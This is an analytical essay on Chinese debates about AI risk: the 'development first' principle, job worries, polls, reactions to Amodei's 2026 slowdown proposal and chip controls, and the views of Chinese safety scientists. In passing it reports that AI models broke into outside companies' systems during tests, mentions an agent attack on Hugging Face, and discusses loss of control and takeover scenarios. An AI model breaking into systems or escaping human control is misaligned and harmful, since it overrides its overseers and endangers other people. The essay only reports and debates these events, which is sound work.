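Xi Jinping used an earlier, positive version of the saying in May 2014, when he told a security summit in Shanghai that for most Asian countries "development means the greatest security". The speech, *New Approach for Asian Security Cooperation* (Xi, 2014), was not about AI, and the later saying may not come from it. Xi also called security "the precondition for development", so he presented the two as dependent on each other, while the later saying mentions only security's dependence on development. Jamestown Foundation's *Development Is the Key to Peace* interprets Xi's line as a new definition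 of security that allowed official writers to treat territorial disputes as secondary to trade.

Article 3 of the final 2023 rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, commits the state to giving equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). In Sheehan's tentative account, this phrase dates from around 2014 and was first used to ask for more attention to security after decades of putting growth first, but by 2023 it was used to ask for more attention to growth.

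Singer and Sheehan attribute such shifts to a cycle in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and control when they feel strong. The saying should therefore have lost some of its force in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. But the economy was still weak, which made Beijing's next moves unusually hard to predict. The idea has survived, and in December 2026 Gao Wen said that "Development is paramount".

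### What the argument assumes

The saying leaves most of the argument unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

- A country that falls behind in technology becomes poor, weak or dependent on others.
- AI is important enough that falling behind in AI would have these effects.
- Safety measures slow AI development.
- The delay does more harm than the measures prevent.

The fear of falling behind rests mainly on history. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, traces it to the slogan "those who fall behind get beaten" (落后就要挨打), which Mao adapted from Stalin. Chinese pupils learn that the late Qing empire missed the industrial revolution and was then defeated and humiliated by European powers and Japan. This is good evidence that backwardness can be ruinous. But a country falls behind only relative to others, so the history is a reason to avoid slowing down alone, not to refuse a slowdown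 that rivals join.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has acknowledged that the AI race itself is dangerous, telling the World Economic Forum in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The quotation appears in MIRI's collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for such remarks.

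Whether safety measures slow development depends on the measure. The 2023 draft would have slowed it, because companies could not have complied. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is far less of a burden. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), a Chinese response to that year's open letters, argues that controlling AI's risks makes its development "steady and healthy". That is plausible for testing. It is less plausible for the six-month pause, which the response also says would not hinder development, because a pause on training larger models delays those models by design.

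The premise about comparing harms is the weakest, because the two harms differ in how likely they are, who suffers them and whether anyone can recover. The word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", helps to hide these differences because people can use it as if they were weighing amounts of a single thing.

### What if the loss is permanent?

The argument for weighing AI risk against economic development is strongest for harms people can repair. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its maker can correct it, and a long delay to prevent every such mistake would probably do more harm than good. The argument is much weaker for extinction or a permanent loss of control, after which economic development would end too, or continue for purposes people had not chosen.

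As a rough calculation, suppose AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, and a one-year halt means losing that year's extra growth for good. Income would then be about 1% lower in every later year, while a catastrophe that ended the economy would eliminate all of it. If we count only income, the halt is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Counting the deaths would lower that threshold, and counting the danger from a rival that kept going would raise it. Even if the lost growth is never recovered, putting development first can be right only if the halt would reduce the risk very little or if falling behind would be almost as bad as the catastrophe, and the saying offers no evidence for either condition.

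A defender could reply that falling behind might also be permanent, if a rival built superintelligence first and used it to keep everyone else weak forever. The Qing defeats don't show this, since China eventually recovered from them, though at terrible cost. But anyone who makes this reply has accepted much of Bostrom's argument. They would also need to explain why China could control its own superintelligence, since an uncontrolled one would endanger China even if it won the race.

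Putting development first is different from denying the risk. Someone who puts growth first but accepts that machines could escape control should still welcome research on the problem, because it doesn't slow development, and should reconsider their priorities if the danger starts to look close. A person who thinks machines could never escape control has no reason to fund that research.

Official Chinese statements usually acknowledge that AI carries risks. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that AI development must be weighed against the security risks, as Bailey and Lin (2025) reported in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, describes the country's objective as seizing the opportunities while guarding against "unchecked development". But if growth takes priority over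 every precaution that would slow it, acknowledging the risks could in practice have the same effect as denying them.

Some Chinese scientists rank safety above economic development when it comes to superintelligence. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explained to a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should be the top priority. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

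### The AI+ plan

"Development" in Chinese AI policy has had a fairly definite meaning since August 2025, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI+ plan to spread AI through six broad areas, from scientific research to government. Its targets are for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). Officials hope AI will help with unequal health care and an ageing workforce.

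The plan makes caution politically harder, because local governments and state companies now have targets to meet. But the targets are for using AI, and existing models are enough for much of that use. A hospital chatbot or a factory inspection system would keep working if every laboratory stopped training larger models. A limit on the most powerful systems would therefore conflict with the plan much less than the saying implies, though it would prevent some new uses that better models would make possible.

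Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan might cause the most trouble if it succeeds. If AI spreads as fast as the party hopes, jobs for graduates could disappear before the state has an answer. Students who enter university at 18 might find at 22 that AI has transformed their field. The plan could also fail in more ordinary ways, for example if indebted local governments waste money on rival projects.

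### Jobs at the centre

Sheehan has twice asked about a dozen Chinese policy specialists to rank AI's risks over the coming decade. Early in 2024 they ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. Early in 2026 they ranked it second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other options, which included catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and a dozen invited people can't represent even the policy world, but the participants inform government regulation and company policy.

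Sheehan traces part of the change to Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing driverless taxis. In June 2024 a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, meaning their livelihoods. A couple of weeks later one of the cars hit a pedestrian, and "rice bowls" became a top topic on social media. Several influential policy specialists separately told Sheehan that the affair had made officials take job losses seriously. One person told him that drivers had paralysed the service by booking cars and cancelling them, but he could find no record of this.

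The AI+ plan itself called for assessments of the risk to employment. Then, in a case that Beijing's labour bureau publicised, an arbitrator ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss someone just because AI could now do the job. A commentary from the state news agency Xinhua agreed, arguing that a company that chooses to adopt AI should bear the risks. At a press conference in October 2026, Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources and social security, announced an employment initiative, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026).

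The State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment on 23 October. Their 18 tasks include early warning of job losses and better protection for workers, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The guidelines also favour using AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, they call for carefully managing the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

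The last provision shows that the Chinese government is willing, at least on paper, to slow the use of AI in some workplaces because of a harm it takes seriously. Its development-first objection to slowing down is therefore not absolute. As with the delivery riders, though, officials can already see this harm.

Fear for jobs also changes what people mean by AI risk. Unlike loss of control, job losses occur when AI does what its owners want. Retraining and limits on dismissal would help workers but do nothing about a system that nobody could switch off. A Chinese official could therefore be very worried about AI but have little interest in alignment.

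The authorities also want to manage worry about AI. A 2026 article in *Science and Technology Daily* argued that both AI and anxiety about technology must be controllable. The article told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will be left behind. This is awkward because the case for national development relies on much the same fear of being left behind.

### What the polls found

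The best-known comparison is a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries. The New York Times reported that 69% of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The gap is wider in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, where more than 85% of Chinese respondents and fewer than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

These figures are weak evidence of how people view the risk of extinction. As Qian points out, some claims about Chinese optimism rest on a question about whether "AI products and services" have more benefits than drawbacks. Someone who likes a translation app could answer yes and still fear superintelligence.

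In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua, asking directly about extinction. They used online platforms open only to current students and paid respondents a small amount. The respondents chose to take part and attended the country's two most prestigious universities, so their answers can't be generalized to the Chinese public. Several questions came from American polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities, most of them about a year older. Some of the answer scales differed, so only the large gaps between the Chinese and American results below are informative.

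| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should developers pause large AI systems worldwide for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 51% yes, 25% no (Rethink Priorities) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 70% yes, 21% no (Rethink Priorities) |
| Could AI cause human extinction? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
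| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |

When asked to rank the likeliest causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last in the Rethink Priorities poll. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk came third overall, after surveillance and misinformation, and received the second-highest number of first places, after surveillance. Many of them may think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but would be worse than almost anything else AI could do. The options included wealth inequality but apparently not unemployment, so the survey can't show whether students feared losing their jobs more than existential risk.

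Although 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, only 25.7% agreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation between the United States and China, and 60.7% disagreed. Most evidently thought that safety depended partly on another country's actions, which the saying about development leaves out.

In a newer poll, reported in August 2026 by Tencent's survey unit and a research centre at Fudan University, 62.0% of respondents feared being replaced by people who understood AI better, and 54.3% feared that AI itself would take their job. China News Service's *AI会不会抢走工作？* (2026) ("Will AI Take Our Jobs?") gives no sample size, so the gap between the figures may not mean much, but both suggest that the public is not carefree about AI. Concern about jobs is common elsewhere too. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports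 pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

### Why so much optimism?

Xinhua's September 2026 item *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* repeated the 69% figure and suggested that the optimism comes from practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. The New York Times had offered similar explanations in March, and also suggested that the authorities may be silencing pessimists.

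The simplest explanation is that people can already see AI's benefits. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, and most leading Chinese models are free. Bai Guo, who teaches at a business school in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people find AI useful while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. But the Tencent and Fudan survey suggests that using AI has mixed effects. Skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an anxiety index and 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt.

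Memories of rapid growth probably matter too. Income per person grew about 25-fold in China between 1980 and 2020, while it doubled in the United States. Sheehan thinks this experience explains why Chinese officials were slow to worry about jobs, since earlier upheavals had left most people much better off. The technology writer Afra Wang described a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops online while drones fly above her flat.

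Not everyone has such memories. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the north-east. If memory explains the optimism, people in north-eastern provinces such as Liaoning should be less hopeful about AI than people in the booming south. A pollster could easily check this by publishing results by province.

Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts by pointing to the different economic outlooks and job prospects of young people in the two countries. But present conditions can't fully explain why young Chinese feel less threatened, because youth unemployment in China is close to 17%.

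Some people also trust the state to prevent harmful AI. Parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government wouldn't permit harmful ones. If such trust is widespread, safety rules may help AI spread, which would be further evidence against the idea that they always slow growth. The students' 85% support for regulation fits this explanation, but they might support regulating any industry, and nobody seems to have asked Chinese respondents how much regulation they want in general.

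Censorship removes some bad news. The authorities have deleted posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. China also has no independent trade unions to campaign against AI. These restrictions could make people more optimistic by hiding failures, or less candid with pollsters. The student survey is some evidence against the second effect. Its respondents gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, yet put surveillance first among AI's risks, even though that is not the safest answer in China.

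Qian argues that much of the enthusiasm is resignation, because people learned from the layoffs of the 1990s that nobody could stop such a change and that the state would not rescue those who missed it. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality. People saw English as the last bus around 2000 and coding as the last bus in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have OpenClaw installed. The Tencent and Fudan respondents' fear of better-trained rivals fits this explanation well.

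On Qian's account, the enthusiasm can be real, because people can find AI useful and still feel that they have no choice about using it. She cites a survey in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. Most polls can't separate hope from resignation because respondents can give only a single verdict. A better poll would have separate questions about whether AI is good for the country, whether it is good for the respondent, and whether the respondent could ignore it without losing out.

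## When are Western warnings read as attempts to hold China back?

People who fear that China will fall behind look closely at who is asking for caution. In September 2026 it was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who asked the AI industry to slow down and, in the same essay, asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese critics have made three separate claims about warnings of this kind:

- The warnings are false or badly exaggerated.
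- The warnings may be true, but American companies profit from them.
- The danger is real, but the proposed remedy would lock in China's disadvantage.

The claims lead to different conclusions. If the warnings are false, nobody needs to do anything. Someone who thinks the warnings are true but that American companies profit from them should look for a more independent source, and someone who objects to the proposed remedy should suggest a fairer one. Commentators often confuse these claims and treat proof that the United States has an interest in chip controls as proof that AI is safe.

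### Dong Ting on who defines the risk

Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, had developed a general version of the suspicion a year earlier in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025). In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely, as they had at earlier conferences, but their countries went on competing. Dong starts by asking why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is existential.

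Dong argues that countries and companies are competing to define AI's risks. Governments could measure the blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon and then design controls. Nobody can prove in the same way whether AI's greatest danger is mass unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, so each party can stress the danger it is best placed to manage. Dong says people now design the governance they want and then define a problem that requires it. In her account, when Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, they make Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics, which lets them build on their experience with data protection, and companies prefer the safety benchmarks that favour their own products.

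Dong doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary, and she writes that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. She includes China among the countries promoting a definition that suits them. She thinks a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would prefer several systems of governance, which she calls "competitive governance laboratories". Countries would try different rules, learn from one another and keep one another in check.

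This would work well for observable harms that stay mostly within one country. If one government requires labels on AI-generated video and another doesn't, regulators can compare the amount of fraud a few years later. It would work badly for loss of control, because a laboratory that lost control of a superintelligence under lax rules would also endanger people in countries with strict ones, and there might be nobody left to learn from the comparison. Dong objects to a comprehensive agreement that replaces all others, so she could consistently accept a narrow one covering the most dangerous systems, though she doesn't propose one.

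Her nuclear example also counts against her diagnosis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed about what a hydrogen bomb could do, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads because each feared that the other would exploit any restraint. Disagreement about definitions probably makes cooperation on AI harder, but it may not be the main obstacle.

### Safety as a global public good

Dong gives China's own definition of AI safety as "a global public good". She explains this to mean that the governance of AI risk should serve everyone's interests and that a few countries should not monopolise it. She describes the definition as a challenge to Western dominance and a call for a world with several centres of power.

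Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. Street lighting is a standard example. Published safety research fits the definition fairly well, since a test for deceptive behaviour works the same way in Beijing and San Francisco and costs almost nothing to copy. Preventing a global catastrophe fits even better, because it would benefit people who had paid nothing towards it. Economists expect too little of such goods to be produced, since everyone hopes that someone else will pay. This is a reason for governments to fund safety research and share its results, along with reports of accidents.

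Chips are different because two laboratories can't use the same chip at full capacity at once and a government can stop its sale, so the formula gives no direct reason to lift export controls. But Chinese diplomats tend to discuss AI governance and access together. In July 2026 Jia Guide, China's representative to the United Nations in Geneva, spoke of helping countries share AI's benefits and of bridging "AI divides", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). This offers poorer countries technology as well as safety, whereas an American company could agree to share its safety tests and still refuse to share its best models.

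Even that compromise would be difficult, because some methods for making a model safer also make it more reliable and so more valuable. The formula also implies that China should want a shared slowdown if the terms are fair, which its Chinese users seldom mention. A slowdown is itself a public good, since everyone gets the extra safety while the developer who slows down bears the burden.

### The September proposal

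By the time Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was already known in China for wanting to restrict Chinese AI. In December 2025 the company's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper urging Washington to take tougher measures. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in Science and Technology Daily, responded that the company should have called for dialogue.

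In the week before Amodei's essay, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 9 September China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as common practice and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said it was willing to hold constructive talks about AI's risks. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the ministry's statement as a reply to Amodei, but the ministry made it three days before his essay appeared.

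Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave as reasons AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wasn't asking companies to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
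2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

Amodei's proposals on China followed from his view that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed. If a rival is six months behind, a company that delays by a year will lose first place. He wanted the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China, and to act against smuggling, distillation and the remote use of foreign data centres. He thought these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". American companies would then slow down by choice, while Chinese companies would slow down because they couldn't get chips. Some analysts already see the controls as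 a slowdown that the United States has imposed on China, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry gave the official reply on 14 September, when a journalist asked him about the essay. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). By "fearmongering" he may have been denying that AI is dangerous, but next to "confrontation" he could just as easily have meant stirring up fear of China. Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI. In December Faisal wrote that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as a way to preserve American technological supremacy, which goes further than what Guo said.

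Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, was much blunter. A commentary on 13 September, which *Beijing Daily* also carried, compared Amodei's appeal to a campaign against *neijuan* (内卷), or exhausting competition, and called it a disguise. An editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But the newspaper also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). This argument against containment assumes that the danger is real.

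The idea of slowing down AI doesn't seem to have provoked this response by itself. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies all said that safety might require slowing down. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) found that mainstream Chinese media gave these remarks some coverage, but that no official statements or major policy debate followed. The hostile response came only after Amodei combined the idea with new restrictions on China. The comparison isn't clean, because his essay also got more attention and appeared just after the distillation charges. Still, Sheehan and Zhuang found that the attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China and only lightly touched on pacing itself.

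### Who made which claim?

Few of the Chinese critics said that AI wasn't dangerous. Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, came closest, though his argument was mainly about motives. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he called the talk of runaway AI a story that investors use to protect their interests, and an excuse for companies whose huge spending hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. The bluntest denials came from President Trump, who blamed "very negative forces" for describing scenarios that he said would not happen, and within days called the fear of extinction a "hoax".

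The claim that American companies profit from these warnings was much more common. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance said Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on price and performance. She thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said a company might exaggerate the danger of its own product because people who believe AI will decide the future of civilisation treat AI companies as "strategic infrastructure" rather than ordinary businesses. He argued that this raises the company's value and makes it harder for newcomers to compete. But he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

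Many Americans were also suspicious of a company that asks for rules while it is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. It objected to letting the industry police itself. Guancha reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous. Global Times used American critics to support its case.

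Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times and one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, made the clearest case that the danger is real but the proposed remedy is unfair. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei Wants to Make the Frontier AI Slowdown a Cage for China's AI"), Hu (2026) accepts that Amodei wants to reduce the risk, but thinks Amodei also wants to hold back Chinese competitors whose models are nearly as good and much cheaper. Hu argues that world politics still determines what happens to AI, so his readers should ask how Washington might use a slowdown.

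In a column the day before, Hu wrote that AI was becoming more self-aware and even showed signs of betraying humanity, but he attributed this to the American way of building it. He compared American AI to an enormous head on a weak body, with too little electricity, manufacturing and practical work to support it, and suggested that such a brain might make trouble out of boredom. He wrote that Chinese AI, by contrast, was growing up healthily inside banks, factories and hospitals.

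Hu's own examples don't fit this theory. He says Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones, so they should soon have similar abilities and faults. He also reports that nearly everyone he knows who uses the OpenClaw agent has put it on a separate computer, for fear that it will steal passwords or do something unexpected. They worry about what an agent can do with access to their files, and a Chinese model in the same program would have the same access. Even if working in a power grid might leave AI less time to be bored, it could also do more damage there.

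Other critics of the remedy worried more about rules than chips. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said in Chen's article that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. In a commentary for Guancha, Li Yuhua called a shared slowdown a 鸿门宴 (*Hongmen yan*), after an ancient banquet where the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li argued that China would probably have to accept testing and monitoring based on American industry standards if it joined, and that Americans could accuse it of shirking responsibility for global safety if it refused.

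This objection is partly about sovereignty. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The Guardian that AI was a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing wouldn't put at risk after years of narrowing the gap. An agreement on frontier AI would need a way to check what companies were doing, perhaps with inspectors like those Amodei wants inside American laboratories. Chinese officials might accept a limit on training but refuse to let foreigners verify it.

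### Support for restraint, and the Hong Kong forum

Some Chinese specialists were more receptive. Sheehan and Zhuang report that influential members of China's AI policy community told them of growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. They found that the wider community doubted Amodei's motives or whether the plan could work, but had not rejected pacing outright. The informants are unnamed, and people who talk to an American think tank may be unusually keen on cooperation. But the informants had less reason to repeat the official line than experts speaking to a state newspaper.

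Hu's column is useful evidence that Amodei had support in China, because Hu had no wish to exaggerate it. He wrote the column partly to answer people in Chinese technology circles who had adopted Amodei's reasoning and saw it as a way to protect humanity, and he said he respected them. Zeng Yi had already argued for putting safety first on superintelligence. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, though the journal didn't call for a slowdown.

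The debate resumed after Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November. Two days later, Gao Wen and other senior figures discussed the subject at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The *South China Morning Post* reported this, and other outlets repeated its account. Gao's remark that "Development is paramount" attracted the most attention. But he also said that restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, according to Kanchwala in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

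Gao's exception covers the kind of AGI his 2021 paper warned about and much of what frightens Amodei, whose new essay proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The two men differ mainly about when to act. Amodei wants to slow the approach to such systems, while Gao would leave general progress alone and restrict only the systems that have the dangerous ability. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. That is a problem for Gao's approach, because restrictions that begin only when a system can rewrite its goals might begin too late.

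Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for a law requiring companies to report incidents. But the comparison supports more delay than he seemed to want, because an airline can't carry passengers on a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it, regardless of demand. Gong also said that AI is something people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Amodei would agree, having written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI.

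### Does the suspicion hold up?

The suspicion is partly correct, since Amodei said openly that he wanted to widen America's lead. His company's lobbying is harder to interpret. Anthropic was asking for chip controls months before he proposed the slowdown, and on other grounds, so he didn't need to invent a danger to ask for them. The record better fits the milder suspicion that he designed the slowdown around a goal he already had.

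None of this shows that Amodei's warning is false. If he would have issued it whether or not AI was dangerous, it would not be evidence either way, and a listener should return to whatever they believed before hearing it. Independent investigations of the Hugging Face attack would be better evidence because they depend less on his word. Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests is also fairly good evidence. It might advertise how powerful the models are, as Liu's argument suggests, but it also exposes the company to lawsuits and investigations. Scientists in China who share the concern are more credible still, since they gain nothing from American chip controls.

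Some of the critics' claims could be tested. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Qi's article, predicted in September that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. By the end of November, Anthropic had announced its six-week delay, and Altman had said that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". Ma was wrong, though the delay was short and both companies kept working on AI in the meantime.

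The objection to the remedy is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if Amodei is sincere, an agreement that preserves an American lead would leave China behind. He compared a limit on AI's pace to the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those two powers were roughly equal in strength. The Chinese critics fear something closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five countries could keep their nuclear weapons and the other members could not acquire any. China was one of the five, and many countries accepted the treaty because they were more afraid of a world with dozens of nuclear powers. An unequal agreement can still be worth signing if the danger is great enough, though the weaker side will usually want something in return.

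Chip controls may also gain little time for caution. Qi reports that the 2026 Stanford AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% after several years of controls. China might have caught up or moved ahead without the controls, so the figure doesn't prove that they failed. But if the true lead is only a few months, then by Amodei's own reasoning, American companies could slow down for only a few months. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, which the controls make harder to get.

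In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to work with it on safety while restricting China's access to computing power. One possible answer is a trade in which Washington relaxes some controls in return for limits that both sides can verify, using tests that Chinese and American specialists write together. Such an offer would help show what the controls are for. Washington could give some of them up if they exist to buy time for safety, because a verified agreement would serve that purpose too, but it would refuse the trade however good the verification was if the controls are meant to keep China behind.

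## Which Chinese scientists share the concern, and what safety research do they do?

China has people who take the danger seriously and people who can measure it, and Chinese and American specialists could not write safety tests together without both. The most famous warnings and the most useful measurements come mostly from different people.

### Yao, Zeng, Xue and Zhang

Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, has given the starkest warning. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. Singer and colleagues note that Xi Jinping has praised Yao's work in a public letter.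 Yao's warning is conditional and gives no date or probability, so someone could agree with it and still think that ordinary precautions will be enough.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. In the short term, he said, people have no protection against machines that exploit their weaknesses, and in the long term they have given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. Zeng talks as if people would have to persuade the machine to protect them, whereas Bostrom would build the right goals into it from the start. That year Zeng also signed the pause letter and a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He directs an institute in Beijing that appears to test Chinese models.

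Xue Lan, a policy scholar, is mainly concerned with who will keep AI under control. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, he, Yao, Hinton, Bengio and others warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems." That year he also led the drafting of a report in which several Chinese institutions called AI safety a global public good, a phrase Dong Ting later presented as China's own.

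Unlike the other three, Zhang Ya-Qin has a business background. He was president of the search company Baidu before he became the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. He signed the extinction statement, co-wrote the *Science* paper and served as a senior adviser to the first *International AI Safety Report*. The paper, which Yao and Xue also co-wrote, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a far more demanding request than a general call for caution.

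The three were still working with foreign colleagues in 2026, when they sat on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). This international list of research priorities includes assessing the risk of losing control and finding ways to control highly capable systems. It came out in July, two months before the quarrel over Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether the quarrel made such collaboration harder.

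Yao, Xue and Zhang all work at Tsinghua and sign many of the same documents, some of them at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Yao helps to convene. Their statements are therefore not independent evidence of concern among Chinese scientists. Singer and colleagues think the group is sincere but describe it as a minority in a policy world focused mostly on development.

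### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang Tiejun has been thinking about superhuman machines for longer than most of the others, and his position is less clear. He has said that AI is scary because it learns nearly everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes how he separates sudden dangers from slow ones. The first atomic bomb alerted everyone at once, but pollution from chemical fertilisers built up before anyone could measure it well. Huang puts the flood of poor machine-written text in the slow group.

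Huang signed the pause letter in 2023. In a mid-2025 interview, he claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. The interviewer also asked whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety. The Chinese word for "contradiction" (矛盾) combines the words for spear and shield, and Huang answered that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

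Huang gave no sign of regretting his signature, and the two positions are just about compatible, since a six-month pause would not make existing AI less capable. But they suggest different priorities. Stronger defences can work well against misuse. If an AI system can find flaws in software, for example, defenders can use it to repair those flaws before criminals get a similar system. The same approach is poorly suited to loss of control, because defenders would have to protect against something that plans better than they do. A pause would give them time to find out whether that is possible.

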